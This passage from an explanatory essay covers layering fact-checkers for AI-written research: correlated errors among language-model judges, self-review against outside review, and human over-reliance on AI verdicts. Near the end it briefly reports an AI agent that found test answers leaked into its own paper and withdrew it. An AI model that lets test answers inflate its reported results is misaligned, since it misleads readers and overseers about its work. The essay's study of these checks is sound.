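A second check can examine only these flags. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 8 real and 5 false flags remain. A person can review those 13 in a little over two hours, and 62% of them are real errors. But the second check can't recover the wrong figure that the first checker missed, and it discards about one that the first checker found, so about two of the ten errors get through.

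Two checkers can instead search separately and pool their flags. If each finds 90% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they find 9.9 of the 10, but their false alarms rise to about 97. The same filter then leaves about 9 real flags and 10 false ones. Pooling helped in Litvak's test, where the best system found 71 of the errors and all the systems together found 93, although Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

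| Arrangement | Wrong figures flagged | Correct figures flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| One checker, then an independent filter | 8.1 | 5.0 | 62% |
| Two independent checkers, then an independent filter | 8.9 | 9.7 | 48% |
| One checker, then a filter that shares its mistakes (correlation 0.56) | 8.6 | 41.2 | 17% |

### When the checks share a model

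The last row of the table uses a correlation from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

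If a checker wrongly flags a share *a* of correct figures, a filter would wrongly flag a share *b* of them, and the correlation between these mistakes is ρ, the share that both flag is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.10 and ρ = 0.56, this is 4.2%, or 41 of the 990 correct figures, so the filter removes only about eight of the checker's false flags. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking figures, so the real correlation could be lower or higher.

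Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). A panel of ten judges, five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4, even though they came from three companies, so using a checker from a different company may help less than one would hope.

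*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger collection of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that their errors were correlated too.

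A program with fixed rules seems to differ more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their program with Claude Opus 5.5 on 35 unsupported numbers that they hadn't used to tune either. The program wrongly accepted 6 and the model 11, with only one in common. If their mistakes were independent, about two would overlap (6 × 11 ÷ 35). The numbers are small, but they support pairing a model with ordinary code where the task allows it. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were correctly sourced.

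### When the checks share a source

Two different checkers will still fail together if they consult the same wrong document. Suppose the filter looks up every flagged figure, and for half of the nine real errors the only other source it finds has copied the first. It will treat the copies as confirmation and clear those errors. About four real flags will remain instead of eight, and the cleared errors will look more reliable than before because they now have two citations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors leave no contradiction to detect if they are consistent with each other.

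A second source only has to be independent at the step where the error could have happened. The local government document about Cerrillos may well rely on the utility's own measurements, but it can still settle the unit because someone stated the unit separately there. It would be much weaker evidence that the water meter was working. An assistant should check where each source got its number and treat two articles that cite the same report as one source. If it can't tell where a number came from, it should record that.

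### The writing model or a separate checker

A model checking its own work tends to raise too many false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. When it reviewed its own answers, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones. A model from another company, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 56% of the wrong answers and only one of the 52 right ones.

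After the outside review, the solver revised its rejected answers and got 64 right. After its own review it got 58 right, which wasn't a significant improvement. Self-review did little damage mainly because the solver kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where it had wrongly objected to a correct one. In the other three, it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

At these rates, self-review of 1,000 figures with 10 errors would flag about 8 or 9 of the errors and 343 correct figures. The outside reviewer would flag about 6 errors and 19 correct figures. These rates probably won't carry over exactly from olympiad problems to figures in documents, and the reviewers differed in ability as well as family. But when errors are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than the last few points of recall.

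Starting a new session is the simplest way to separate writing from checking. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a model reviewed 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 21.7% when it reviewed the work a second time in the session that had produced it. The new session's advantage over a single review in the original session wasn't significant.

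Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added reviewers from other companies. One review by the writing model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two by the writing model found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors to the mixed pair's 82, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Every outside reviewer scored higher than the writing model on documents, but the writing model scored highest on code. Because a research assistant writes mostly prose, the document result is a reason to prefer an outside checker.

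Agents with separate roles can still share assumptions. Torres (2026) reports in the newsletter *No. 036* that, for this reason, a team in a protein design competition found a separate reviewer agent useful but not a guarantee of correctness. Torres also describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that draws its reviewers from different model families where possible and records every review and decision in a public log.

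### How people use a checker's verdict

People who read a checker's verdict can repeat its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An editor could likewise accept a wrong verdict from a checker that has been right for weeks.

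Showing people the evidence without the verdict seems safer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The study concentrated on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
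| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues then let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave raters the other 280 along with the evidence. This arrangement was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

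A check that flags a number could show an editor the source passage, the population and the division, and let the editor decide whether 0.16 litres a day is possible. The editor should also know whether the evidence comes from more than one source. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) studied 22 people checking an article with several tools and found that trust in the AI grew when the tools agreed. But the tools shared one dataset, so they could all agree on a figure that was wrong in the dataset.

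Model-written critiques can help reviewers find more errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find faults in code. It found substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Reviewers who started from its critique found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They deleted the model's comments more often than they added their own, so they mainly filtered its output. CriticGPT is now old, and a current model would presumably leave people fewer bugs to add.

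### Using, qualifying or dropping a figure

An assistant shouldn't drop a figure just because a check failed to confirm it. In a final test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could not certify 31 numbers, but 19 of them were correctly sourced. In the arithmetic for a single checker, dropping every flagged figure would remove about 50 correct figures along with 9 wrong ones.

If doubt remains, the assistant can look for a statement that is true under every plausible reading. For Cerrillos, "more than one thousand times" is true only if the residents' consumption was in litres. The wording of Hao's correction, "could use more water than the entire population", is true either way, so Hao could have printed it in the first edition without an answer from the utility. If no useful statement is true under every reading, the assistant should leave the figure out and say what it couldn't establish.

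Any doubt about a figure belongs in the sentence that uses it, because few readers will look elsewhere. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users of AI chat systems rarely examined the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but users hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%.

A warning should also be specific, such as "The table gives no unit", so that the reader has something to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong answers from AI, and found that general warnings that a system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Sources and visible inconsistencies did more to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Evidence on highlighting doubtful passages is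 mixed. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in a shopping experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), but in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) participants rated a version with highlighting below the plain one in every category.

### Telling later users about a correction

If every calculated figure lists its inputs, a program can also trace an input to everything calculated from it. When the unit of the Cerrillos figure changes, the program can find the consumption per person, the ratio and every report that contains either one. A source may be corrected months after the assistant read it, so the assistant also needs to recheck its important sources periodically.

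Some agents in the twelve-week experiment reacted quickly to news of an error. About 100 seconds after the journal's editor warned about the three faulty submissions, another agent audited its own paper, found that answers to the test had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak. Twenty of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected a claim of their own before publication. Maier doesn't report how many agents should have reacted to the warning but didn't. The agents also shared a server and chat rooms, unlike most authors who cite each other.

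Outside such a system, the assistant can't know everyone who has used a figure. It can put the correction on the same page as the original, where it is easy to find, and give the old value, the new value, the date, and whether the error is suspected or confirmed. With such a notice, the July 2026 newsletter that still called the Cerrillos error "likely" might have given the error's current status. The notice should also include the evidence, because the spinach legend spread when people repeated a report of an error without checking it.
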